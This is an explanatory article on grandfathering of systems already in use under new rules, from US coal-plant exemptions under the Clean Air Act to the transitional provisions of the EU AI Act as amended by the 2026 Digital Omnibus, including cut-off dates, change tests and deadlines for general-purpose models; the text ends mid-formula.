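# Grandfathering of automated systems already in use under new AI rules

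## What grandfathering is and how it differs from precedent

Grandfathering means exempting systems already in use from a new rule, wholly or in part, for a time or indefinitely. By the time a law on hiring software or a standard for medical devices takes effect, employers and hospitals have usually been using such products for years, and lawmakers have to decide how to treat them. The term dates from the voting laws of the Jim Crow era. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) recounts how US states set high barriers to voting and waived them for anyone whose grandparent had been an eligible voter, which in practice meant white citizens.

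A manufacturer or an army that wants approval for a new system can point to a similar older one that the authorities accepted, and ask for the same treatment or a lighter review. This is an argument from precedent, which works quite differently from an exemption.

Lawmakers can choose among four designs for dealing with systems already in use. The first is an indefinite exemption, which keeps anything sold or in use by a cut-off date outside the rule for as long as it lasts. US emission standards for cars work this way, since a car has to meet only the standard for its own model year. The second is an exemption until an end date, which gives owners a fixed period to make the old system comply or withdraw it. The third is an exemption until the system changes, with a change test that defines which modifications count. The EU AI Act takes this approach for most high-risk AI systems, such as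 hiring and credit-scoring software. The fourth design applies the rule immediately to all systems, old and new. Court-made liability rules are a familiar example. Kaplow (1986) points out in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that firms get no relief when judges change what counts as negligence. Lawmakers also mix the designs, for instance by exempting old systems until they change and also setting an end date.

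### Why exempt old systems, and why not

Owners tend to argue first that they bought or built in reliance on one set of rules, and that a sudden change upsets plans they made in good faith. Hsu (2006), a law professor writing about US air pollution law, describes this as the reasoning behind the exemption that Congress gave existing plants in 1977. On this reasoning, a democratic government does not change the rules in the middle of the game, and investors would hold back if it did.

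The cost of retrofitting can also justify grandfathering. In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (working paper 2005, published 2006), a survey of rules whose standards depend on when a unit entered service, the economist Robert Stavins grants that it is often cheaper, at least in the short term, to fit new controls while building a plant than to add them afterwards. Shavell explains in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008) that adjusting to a new rule costs money, and society gains only the improvement over whatever the owner did to comply with the old one. Suppose a factory's filter stops 80 percent of its smoke and a new rule requires 95 percent. A newcomer that buys the better filter prevents 95 percent of its smoke, while the old factory pays at least as much to prevent a further 15 percent. It can therefore make sense to require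 the better filter only of the newcomer.

Continuity of service matters where people depend on the old system and nobody can yet supply a compliant one. Switching off a hospital's pumps on the day a new standard takes effect could hurt patients more than the defect the standard is meant to fix. A clear cut-off date also gives owners legal certainty, because the date of sale determines which law applies.

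The obvious drawback of grandfathering is that the hazard behind the rule stays in use. Kaplow doubts that owners deserve protection from legal change at all. He considers legal change a risk much like other business risks, such as a fall in demand. Governments normally leave those risks to the market, because investors who bear a risk have a reason to prepare for it, while those who expect an exemption do not. *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity*, a law review reply, argues that guaranteed grandfathering is the efficient policy for some tax changes. This might be true of a tax credit, because investors who suspect that the government will withdraw the credit once they have built will want a larger one at the outset. The argument is weaker for safety rules, where the government has seldom promised owners anything in exchange for building.

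Exemptions also delay replacement, and Stavins sets out the mechanism in a small model. A machine brings in net revenue NR each year and costs C(t) to maintain, a sum that grows with its age t. With an interest rate r, a purchase price M and a working life of T years, a firm buys the machine if

∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt ≥ M,

that is, if its discounted earnings cover its price. Competition drives the profit on the last machine to zero, and owners then retire a machine once its yearly maintenance equals its yearly revenue, C(T) = NR. Now let a rule add costs to new machines only. M goes up, firms buy fewer machines, and NR has to rise before buying pays again. But the old machines earn the higher NR too, so their maintenance takes longer to catch up with it. Suppose maintenance starts at zero and grows by $5,000 a year. With net revenue of $100,000, owners scrap the machine after 20 years;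 with $120,000, after 24.

If newer machines are also cleaner, a stricter rule for new ones can increase pollution for a while. Stavins reports Howard Gruenspecht's estimates that the 1981 US car standards reduced new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years. Because people kept their old cars longer, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards. By 1990 they were 4.5 percent lower, because cars wear out fast enough for the effect to pass. Stavins expects the biggest problems where equipment lasts for decades, newer models are much better than older ones, and old equipment gets dirtier with age. Automated systems vary widely in how long they last. A trading algorithm may be used for months and an air defence system for thirty years.

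Such exemptions are common partly because they benefit incumbents. A costly rule that applies only to newcomers is a barrier to entry, and Stavins argues that established firms often want strict standards for new plants for that reason. The exemptions are also convenient for legislators, since the people who will pay for the rules at unbuilt factories don't yet know that they will. California's car owners fought off a retrofit requirement in the 1960s, whereas future buyers of new cars had no comparable lobby.

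Peter Huber, a lawyer and engineer, described this split across risk regulation as a whole in 1983, in the law review article *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* and a shorter piece, *Exorcists versus Gatekeepers*. Agencies act as gatekeepers toward new hazards, requiring the applicant to show that a product is safe before it enters the market. They act as exorcists toward old hazards, and must show that a product is dangerous before they can remove it from the market. Huber thought this perverse. He later wrote in *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* that new technologies are on average safer than the ones they replace, yet regulators examine them far more closely. That generalization may not hold for a system that works with less human supervision than its predecessor.

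### Old power plants under the US Clean Air Act

Coal-fired power plants are the best-measured case of grandfathering. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited large coal boilers begun after 1971 to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit programme that also required new boilers to cut sulfur dioxide by up to 90 percent from what the fuel would otherwise emit. In practice, they needed a scrubber to remove the gas from the exhaust. Bialek and colleagues cite official estimates of $25 million to $150 million to install one on a 100-megawatt boiler, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run it. Getting the permit took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014. Existing boilers were exempt from all these requirements unless their owners modified them.

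Congress expected the exemption to run out by itself. Lawmakers estimated that a boiler would last around 30 years, and Senator Howard Baker told a hearing that most of the 200 coal plants then over twenty years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But in 2018 more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running. Court papers show that by the late 1980s some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had decayed so far that they were often or always out of service. To keep them in use, Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original cost of the generating unit. In the mid-2000s only about a quarter of all US power plants had fully updated pollution controls, according to Potts in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*.

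The boilers may have lasted so long because they were sturdier than Congress thought, rather than because they were exempt. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, the published version of the 2022 paper, tried to isolate the exemption's effect by comparing exempt boilers with regulated ones while allowing for differences in state sulfur rules. They found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, and added about 1,150 operating hours a year. Those figures imply a yearly retirement rate of about 4 percent without the exemption and 1.6 percent with it. If those rates held steady for twenty years, 44 boilers in a hundred would survive without the exemption and 72 with it. The team estimates that the extra sulfur dioxide does up to $2.5 billion in damage a year. That estimate deserves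 less confidence than the retirement figure, because the working version put the damage at up to $65 billion.

Other findings are more mixed. An older study that Stavins cites, covering 1969 to 1983, found that environmental regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22 percent, but it mostly found no effect of age on emissions. Bialek and colleagues review research on commercial printing and paint manufacturing that found no significant link between the exemption and the age of facilities. Exempt plants were also still subject to state sulfur limits, and the exemption made less difference where those limits were strict.

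Much of the legal fighting has been over the change test. Under the statute, any physical or operational change that increases a plant's emissions is a modification. In 1975 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made an exception for routine maintenance, repair and replacement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air*, utilities began to spread out their rehabilitation work to fit the maintenance schedule. The Clinton administration read the exception narrowly, so that many of those projects broke the law, and brought enforcement cases in 1999. According to the National Academies, the EPA under President Bush wrote a rule in 2003 that treated some equipment replacement as routine, but a court suspended it before it took effect and struck it down in 2006. The fighting was also over how to measure an increase in emissions. A refurbished boiler may emit no more per hour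 than before but run for many more hours, which raises its total emissions. In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007), the subject of Rabinowitsh's case note *Bringing New Source Review Back*, the Supreme Court rejected an appeals court's view that only the hourly rate could count.

Congress could have ended the argument by setting a date for the exemption to expire. *Billboards and Big Utilities*, a Yale Law Journal note, describes a Senate bill of October 1998 that would have given the exempt units ten years to meet New Source Review. The bill never passed, and the disputes have continued. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an EPA rule that lets owners subtract a project's emission cuts from its increases at the first step of the New Source Review test. *DC Circuit Upholds Project Emissions Accounting* (NSR Law Blog, 2026) explains that the court left room for later challenges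 to projects whose cuts come well after the increases. In September the EPA (2026) repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants, including the guidelines for existing coal, oil and gas steam units and the carbon capture standard for existing coal units that undergo a large modification.

Even a clear change test can penalise improvement. Stavins gives the example of an upgrade that gets more electricity out of each unit of fuel. The plant becomes cheaper to run, so it will run more and its projected emissions rise. The owner may then lose the exemption even if pollution across the region falls. Bushnell and Wolfram, in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found some evidence that the risk of enforcement reduced capital spending at plants.

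A looser test has drawbacks too. In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, Nash and Revesz (2007) accept that the Bush administration's policy encouraged some useful modernisation, but argue that it discouraged other useful modernisation, and that owners have even more reason to keep an old plant going when they can renew it without meeting the new standards. They see no fairness case for exemptions without significant limits. Choosing a test is harder for software because its owners change it so often. Some owners would leave their systems unpatched if a security patch ended the exemption, but if only a complete rewrite ended it, a system could change beyond recognition through successive updates and stay exempt.

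### Exemption and precedent

A grandfathering exemption protects a system already in use, while a precedent argument uses that system to ease the approval of another. In 1980, the owner of a coal boiler from 1965 could keep running it without a scrubber, but could not build an identical boiler next door and cite the old one as a reason to leave the scrubber out. US medical device law does allow this kind of argument. A manufacturer can get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an older device already legally on the market.

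Grandfathering and precedent have opposite economic effects. Exempting old systems makes new ones relatively more expensive and slows their introduction, whereas precedent makes a new system cheaper to introduce if it resembles an old one. An exemption also covers fewer systems as the old ones wear out, while a precedent can spread. Once the authorities accept a new system, the developer of its successor can cite it in turn, and after several rounds the newest system may have little in common with the one that was examined in full. The two can also combine. If an old product never had to meet the current standard and is then used as the comparison for a new one, the new product inherits the gap in testing.

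When the newer system is also more autonomous, the precedent argument needs the extra premise that the added autonomy does not change the risk. The older system may have a good record because an operator checked each step, in which case that record is poor evidence about a successor that acts without the operator.

Companies and governments cite precedents freely, but the approving authority may ignore them, so citations alone don't show that precedent eases approval. Better evidence would be that the authority accepted a laboratory comparison in place of a clinical trial or finished its review sooner, or that the applicant spent less. Each of these needs to be compared with what happened to similar systems that had no precedent to cite, because systems with close predecessors may be simpler and safer to begin with, which could by itself explain a short review. More recalls or accidents among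 systems approved on the basis of precedent may indicate that the authority relied too heavily on the resemblance. Good outcomes would not show that precedent had no effect, because an easier route to approval is sometimes justified.

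## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its heaviest duties for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift or medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and make sure that people can oversee it. Before the first sale, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements. Organisations that use the system,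 called deployers, have lighter duties.

Most of the high-risk rules do not cover systems that were on the market before the rules began to apply. Article 111(2) exempts these systems until their design changes significantly, and the exemption has no end date for private users. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, rewrote the article with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards were late, and moved the cut-off date, so systems sold during the delay are also exempt.

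### The cut-off dates

The Act that the European Union (2024) originally adopted had a single cut-off date for high-risk systems, 2 August 2026. The rules for Annex III uses were to start on that day, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. They now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Omnibus also replaced the cut-off date in Article 111(2) with a reference to "the date of application of Chapter III", which contains the high-risk rules.

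| Old system | Original cut-off date | Cut-off date now | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | None, or 2 August 2030 if intended for public authorities |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | None, or 2 August 2030 if intended for public authorities |
| Components of large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

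The later cut-off date exempts another sixteen months of sales of hiring tools and other Annex III systems. For AI in products, it exempts another two years of sales, although the rules for these systems start only one year later than planned. Under the original text, a lift controller first sold in early 2027 would have missed the cut-off date and had to comply from August 2027. It is now exempt, as is other AI in products first sold before August 2028.

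The final law postponed the rules and also moved the cut-off date for the exemption. Had lawmakers left that date alone, someone who started selling a hiring tool in January 2027 would have had until December to make it comply, but would not have escaped the rules. Some lawyers expected the date to stay. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* advised that the Omnibus talks had not dealt with the exemption and that 2 August 2026 still stood. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, gave the same date. But the Commission had proposed a later date for Annex III systems in November 2025, as the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed "Digital Omnibus on AI" Regulation* (2026) pointed out.

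The new wording is less precise than a date, because the parts of Chapter III start at different times. Sections 1 to 3, which define high-risk systems and set out the duties, apply from the two dates above. Section 4, on the bodies that carry out outside assessments, has applied since August 2025. Section 5, on standards, assessment procedures and registration, applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Read literally, "the date of application of Chapter III" could mean any of these four dates. The sensible reading is the date on which Sections 1 to 3 begin to apply to the kind of system in question. Recital 39 of the Omnibus supports this reading, as it refers to systems sold before "the relevant provisions" apply. Some doubt remains about systems that are high-risk on both grounds. For example, software that ranks emergency patients by urgency can be both an Annex III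 use and a medical device, and Article 111(2) does not settle which date applies.

The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of Annex I covering products to which the AI Act's requirements apply only through sector-specific law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Whether older machines containing AI will be exempt therefore depends largely on how the Commission drafts these requirements.

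### One early sale exempts the whole model

Recital 39 also covers copies sold after the cut-off date, an issue the original Act left open. If a provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit in the EU before that date, it may go on selling other units of the same "type and model" with no new duties or certificates, as long as the design stays the same.

EU product law normally treats each individual item as placed on the market separately, according to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules. A toaster made in 2029 therefore has to meet the rules of 2029 even if the model dates from 2025. The AI Act exemption, by contrast, covers new copies of a system already on sale. The provider of an exempt hiring tool can supply a thousand new customers, so the number of exempt copies can keep growing after the cut-off date. The exemption for old US coal boilers was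 narrower because it did not extend to new copies. The AI Act exemption resembles an argument from precedent, in that a new copy escapes review because an older one was already on sale, but it does not cover successor systems.

It does not take much to qualify. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, shows that supplying a system in the course of business counts as making it available even when it is free of charge. Under that wording, supplying one free copy to one employer in November 2027 might be enough. A trial could also count. Providers often give selected business customers a "private preview" of an unfinished version, and Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that it is unclear when such testing becomes placing on the market. Providers usually prefer that it not count,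 because the rules then do not yet apply, but in late 2027 some will want it to count so that their systems qualify.

The recital requires the first sale to be lawful but does not explain what that covers. A system that broke one of the Act's own prohibitions would presumably fail this requirement. It is less clear whether a hiring tool would fail it because its provider had trained the tool on CVs in breach of data protection law.

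The type-and-model rule also appears only in a recital. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but the EU's Court of Justice has long held that they cannot override the articles. Article 111(2) covers "high-risk AI systems" already on the market, which could mean individual copies or a whole product line, so a court would probably follow the recital. Still, a provider that plans to sell an old model for ten years is relying on a recital, which has less legal force than an article.

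The exemption covers all of a system's operators, including its provider, importers, distributors and deployers. An employer that buys an exempt tool in 2029 therefore has none of the Act's duties for users of high-risk systems, such as assigning someone competent to oversee the tool. EU data protection, consumer and product safety law still applies, the Act allows member states to protect workers further, and a rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination. But discrimination may be harder to prove when nobody had to document how the tool was trained or tested.

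### Which changes end the exemption

Article 111(2) ends the exemption for systems that undergo "significant changes in their designs" after the cut-off date. The Act does not define the phrase. Under Recital 177 of the original Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change made after the system went on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which it was assessed.

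The definition of a substantial modification allows for updates that the provider planned. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after its sale are not a substantial modification if the provider set them out in the initial assessment and documented them. A provider can describe in advance how it will retrain a hiring tool each year and the error limits it will observe, and then retrain within those limits without a new assessment. Retraining that goes beyond the plan may be a substantial modification if it affects, for example, the tool's accuracy for women or older applicants.

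Schnurr, who was writing for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank with Apple and Microsoft among its members, describes how quickly this becomes difficult. His example is a retailer with a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to assess current staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. But he finds four smaller changes hard to classify:

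- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, with the same data and functions.
- It retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist threshold through the vendor's own settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which noticeably changes the tool's accuracy.

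In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the Commission list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as the EU's medical device authorities have done for software.

The definition is also hard to apply to exempt systems, because it compares the changed system with its initial conformity assessment and an old system never had one. Schnurr makes this point about general-purpose systems, and it applies here too. It is also odd to ask whether a change affects compliance with requirements that the system never had to meet. On a strict reading, no change can have been "planned" in an assessment that never took place, so even routine retraining ends the exemption if it affects accuracy or bias. A more lenient authority might compare the system with whatever documentation existed at the cut-off date and accept retraining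 as normal maintenance. The strict reading follows the definition more closely, but it would end many exemptions within a year or so.

Recital 39 adds to the uncertainty because it allows further sales as long as the design "remains unchanged", but then names only a "significant change" as the event that makes the rules apply. If a vendor fixes a bug that made its tool misread dates and alters nothing else, the design has changed, yet nobody would call the fix significant. "Unchanged" is probably loose drafting for "not significantly changed", which is also what the article requires. Another possible reading is that copies already in use stay exempt after small changes, while new copies must be identical to the old ones. But vendors patch software so often that this reading would make the permission to sell further copies almost worthless.

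A change of purpose is harder to resolve. Recital 177 covers significant changes in a system's design "or intended purpose", and Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act beyond high-level overviews* describes the test the same way, but Article 111(2) mentions only design. A vendor might, for example, start marketing its exempt tool for ranking applicants as a tool for deciding which employees to dismiss, without changing the code. The vendor can argue that the article prevails over the recital, and that lawmakers rewrote the paragraph in 2026 without adding purpose. An authority can reply that recital 177 equates significant changes with substantial modifications, which include changes of purpose. The vendor's reading fits the text better, but the authority's fits the aim of the Act better, because a tool's risk depends heavily on what people use it for.

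The Commission's non-binding draft guidelines treat a general-purpose assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for all kinds of work without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Such an assistant would therefore seem to be exempt if it went on sale before December 2027. If the provider had clearly ruled out use in hiring, the assistant would not have been high-risk, so the exemption for old high-risk systems would not cover it. If a customer then turned it into a CV-screening tool in 2029, Article 25 would make the customer the provider of a new high-risk system, with all the duties that involves.

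Customers can also end an exemption by substantially modifying a high-risk tool. An employer that does so becomes the tool's provider under the same article. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation and help with the assessment, but that documentation may not exist if the tool was exempt.

The test can also miss changes that matter. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. If the first system's vendor recalibrates it, the alarms may become less reliable. If the alarm system were exempt, it would stay exempt, because its own design would not have changed.

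As with the coal boilers, a change test can discourage improvement. A vendor that discovers in 2029 that its exempt tool underrates applicants with career breaks can retrain it and risk a full conformity assessment, or leave it alone and stay exempt. But software depends more on other companies than a boiler does. Many newer hiring tools send CVs to a general-purpose model that another firm runs, and when that firm retires the model, the vendor has to switch to another. If authorities treat such a switch as significant, exemptions for these tools may last only a few years. Exemptions for older tools that run on a company's own servers could last much longer. Giving either kind of tool the ability to use other software and act with less supervision would probably end its exemption, since Schnurr gives this as an example of a change that can affect compliance.

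### Public authorities, EU databases and banned practices

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems already in use and "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The Omnibus did not change this date. An Annex III system in this group therefore has at most two years and eight months between the start of the rules and the end of its exemption, rather than the four years originally planned. Recital 177 justifies the stricter treatment on grounds of public accountability. A person can often avoid a particular employer or bank, but not the office that decides on their benefits or asylum claim.

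Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A vendor that markets its tool only to companies might argue that the tool is not intended for public authorities, even if a ministry buys it through a reseller. The argument would be much weaker if the vendor had bid directly for the ministry's contract.

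Article 111(1) sets a separate rule for AI components of the EU's large databases on borders, visas, asylum and criminal records, such as the Schengen Information System. Components in place before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030. The Omnibus did not adjust the 2027 cut-off to the new timetable, so a component added in September 2027 would miss it but still qualify for the general exemption. Because public authorities use the component, it would have to comply by 2 August 2030, five months before older components.

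The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to both old and new systems, because Article 111(2) expressly leaves Article 5 unaffected. They cover practices such as social scoring, building facial recognition databases by mass scraping of images, and inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, with narrow exceptions. An employer that had bought emotion-recognition software in 2020 to infer its workers' emotions had to stop using it for that purpose on 2 February 2025, when the first prohibitions took effect.

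The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about four months after the law entered into force. Providers may not supply a system that is meant to produce such material, or one that foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system for that purpose. Recital 39 limits its type-and-model rule to the exemption in Article 111(2). Under the ordinary approach of counting each copy, supplying a prohibited app to a new customer today is therefore a new breach, even if the app was launched in 2025, before the ban existed.

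Article 111 also sets deadlines for general-purpose models and for systems that generate synthetic content, which work differently from the exemption for high-risk systems.

### Two hiring tools

If a vendor sells a CV-screening tool to a single retailer on 15 November 2027, the tool is exempt, because CV screening is an Annex III use and the cut-off date is 2 December 2027. A rival that launches a very similar tool on 3 December must first meet all the requirements, including risk management, checks on training data and technical documentation, and enter the tool in an EU database. Providers of hiring tools can carry out the conformity assessment themselves, but the rival still has costs that the first vendor does not.

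In 2029 the first vendor sells its tool to fifty more employers. If the design has not changed, recital 39 exempts all fifty copies, and none of the employers has a deployer's duties under the Act. The rival's customers do have those duties, even though their tool does the same job.

The rival has one advantage, which is that it wrote annual retraining into its conformity assessment and can therefore update its tool within the limits it set. The first vendor has no assessment that could include such a plan, so each time it retrains its tool, it risks an authority calling the change significant. If it avoids retraining for that reason, by 2029 it may be selling a tool trained on the job market of 2027.

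The first vendor also supplies a city council in 2029. It signed the contract itself, so it can hardly deny that the tool is intended for a public authority, and the council's copy has to comply by 2 August 2030. The copies at private employers have no such deadline. This narrower reading is safer because recital 39 applies the type-and-model approach only to the start of the exemption. However, "systems intended to be used by public authorities" could describe the product rather than the copy, in which case the council sale would bring the whole model under the end date. If the type-and-model approach extends the exemption to later copies, it is not obvious why the approach should not apply to the end date too.

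In October 2030 the vendor rebuilds the tool around a new model that also assesses video interviews. This is a significant change under any interpretation, so the new version needs a conformity assessment before the vendor can sell it. An employer that keeps the old version on its own servers can continue to use it without taking on the Act's duties. If the vendor runs the tool online and updates every customer at once, the exemption ends for all of them. The vendor then has the same duties as its rival, which took them on almost three years earlier.

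Had lawmakers kept the old cut-off date, both tools would have had to comply from December 2027.

### The loophole dispute

*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported criticism of the exemption in April, while the Omnibus was still under negotiation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the exemption was "a loophole" and "a weak spot". He argued that the delay rewards companies for selling early, most of all for selling the riskiest systems, because those escape the most duties. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares that a hiring tool sold before December 2027 could stay outside the law indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected some companies to rush risky products to market. The final law kept the features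 they objected to.

Criticism began before the delay, when Hogan Lovells described a "regulatory loophole" for older high-risk systems under the original timetable. The EU's data protection authorities had objected even earlier. On 20 January 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the Omnibus. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the two bodies recalled that they had issued a joint opinion in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, opposing an exemption for systems already on the market.

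In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) concentrated on the delay. They were concerned about postponing core rules while AI was developing so fast, and asked lawmakers to keep the original dates for some duties, such as transparency, where possible. They supported the Omnibus's aim of making the Act easier to apply and did not reject the proposal as a whole. According to Abreu Advogados, the joint opinion also warned that a movable starting date would undermine legal certainty. The Commission had proposed to start the rules six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines as a backstop. Lawmakers addressed the objection by turning those deadlines into fixed starting dates.

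Supporters of the delay answer that companies could not reasonably comply in August 2026. Providers normally show that they meet EU product rules by following harmonised standards, and those for high-risk AI were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, adds that member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. In recital 40, the European Union concludes that these delays risked raising costs so much that keeping the date was not justified, and says the new dates give the time needed to adapt. It also calls on the Commission, for legal certainty, to have its compliance support ready in good time. EU officials quoted in The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* described the change as "about timing, not watering down the law".

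The lack of standards is a good reason to start the rules later, but it does not explain why systems sold during the delay should be exempt afterwards. Missing standards make it hard to comply in 2026, but by 2029 the standards should have been available for some time. The better argument for moving the cut-off date is that a provider designing a tool in early 2027 does not yet know exactly what the standards will require, and may have to rebuild it soon after launch. That would justify extra time, but lawmakers could still have given private users an end date, as they did for public authorities, and the recitals do not explain why they did not.

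The exemption's effect is harder to judge. The cut-off date for hiring tools is still a year away, and there is no good evidence yet of a rush to market. Some large employers may insist on tools that meet the Act even if the law does not require it. Frequent updates may also keep many exemptions from lasting as long as Caroli fears, particularly if authorities read the change test strictly. But exempt systems do not have to be registered, so authorities may struggle to learn how many there are or whether anyone has changed them.

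The new wording could also enlarge the exemption again. The original Act named a date, which lawmakers had to change deliberately. Article 111(2) now refers to the date Article 113 sets for the high-risk rules, so any further postponement would automatically exempt systems sold in the meantime. Another postponement could happen if the standards are late again. A contributor to the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (September 2026) called the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and wrote that Brussels had merely bought itself more time.

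## General-purpose models and content generators under the EU AI Act

The AI Act exempts old high-risk systems until their design changes significantly, but it sets deadlines for two other groups of older products. Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, they have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. This duty began on 2 August 2026, but providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems that were already on sale.

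Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current wording of both rules. Article 111(3), on models, was part of the original Act, and the European Union added Article 111(4), on content generators, through the Digital Omnibus. Neither paragraph depends on whether a system is later changed, so a provider that never changes its old model still has to comply. Both require providers to "take the necessary steps in order to comply" by the deadline. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on models interprets this as requiring actual compliance by that date, although the wording could suggest that a serious effort is enough.

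### What providers of older models must do

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Stack, a technology news site, reported around the time the rules began that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute, and another 126 that might have been. Some of these models may not have been on sale in the EU.

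The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, and their providers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Models released before August 2025, whatever their size, are exempt from all these duties until August 2027.

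Some of these obligations are hard to meet after a model has been trained. A company that trained a model in 2023 may have deleted the web pages it used, or never recorded which sites had opted out of AI training. To honour those opt-outs now, it would have to retrain the model or attempt "unlearning" (removing the influence of particular data from a finished model). The Commission does not require providers of older models to do either if it is impossible for past actions, if some information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such cases in their copyright policy and their summary of the training content.

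The Commission probably means to accept an incomplete summary, although the guidelines, read literally, excuse providers only from retraining and unlearning, not from documenting the data. It would make little sense to ask a provider to explain why information is missing and then fine it for the gap. The Commission offers no similar relief from the duties for models with systemic risk. Those duties are easier to meet late, because a provider can test an old model without knowing exactly what data it was trained on.

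An old model can therefore meet the deadline and still have gaps in its records that the Commission would not accept in a new one. If the Commission instead ordered a provider to retain a large model only after retraining it, the provider would probably withdraw it, because retraining can cost about as much as building the model. The guidelines do not affect copyright law, so an author whose books went into the model can still sue. In practice, the guidelines also bind only the Commission's own enforcement, since the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

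### When a changed model counts as new

A model first released after August 2025 gets no extra time to comply, so it matters whether a modified model counts as a new one. That depends on who modifies it.

The Commission considers a model to be the same model after its original provider modifies it. In its view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities, and includes everything the provider later does to it. A provider can therefore release an upgraded version in 2026 under a new name and keep the 2027 deadline, as long as the version builds on a pre-training run whose model was on the market before August 2025. Outsiders may find this difficult to check, because companies don't always reveal which versions share a pre-training run.

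Another company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version expressly limits this threshold to other companies.

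If a company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it instead uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

For many language models, the guidelines allow a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

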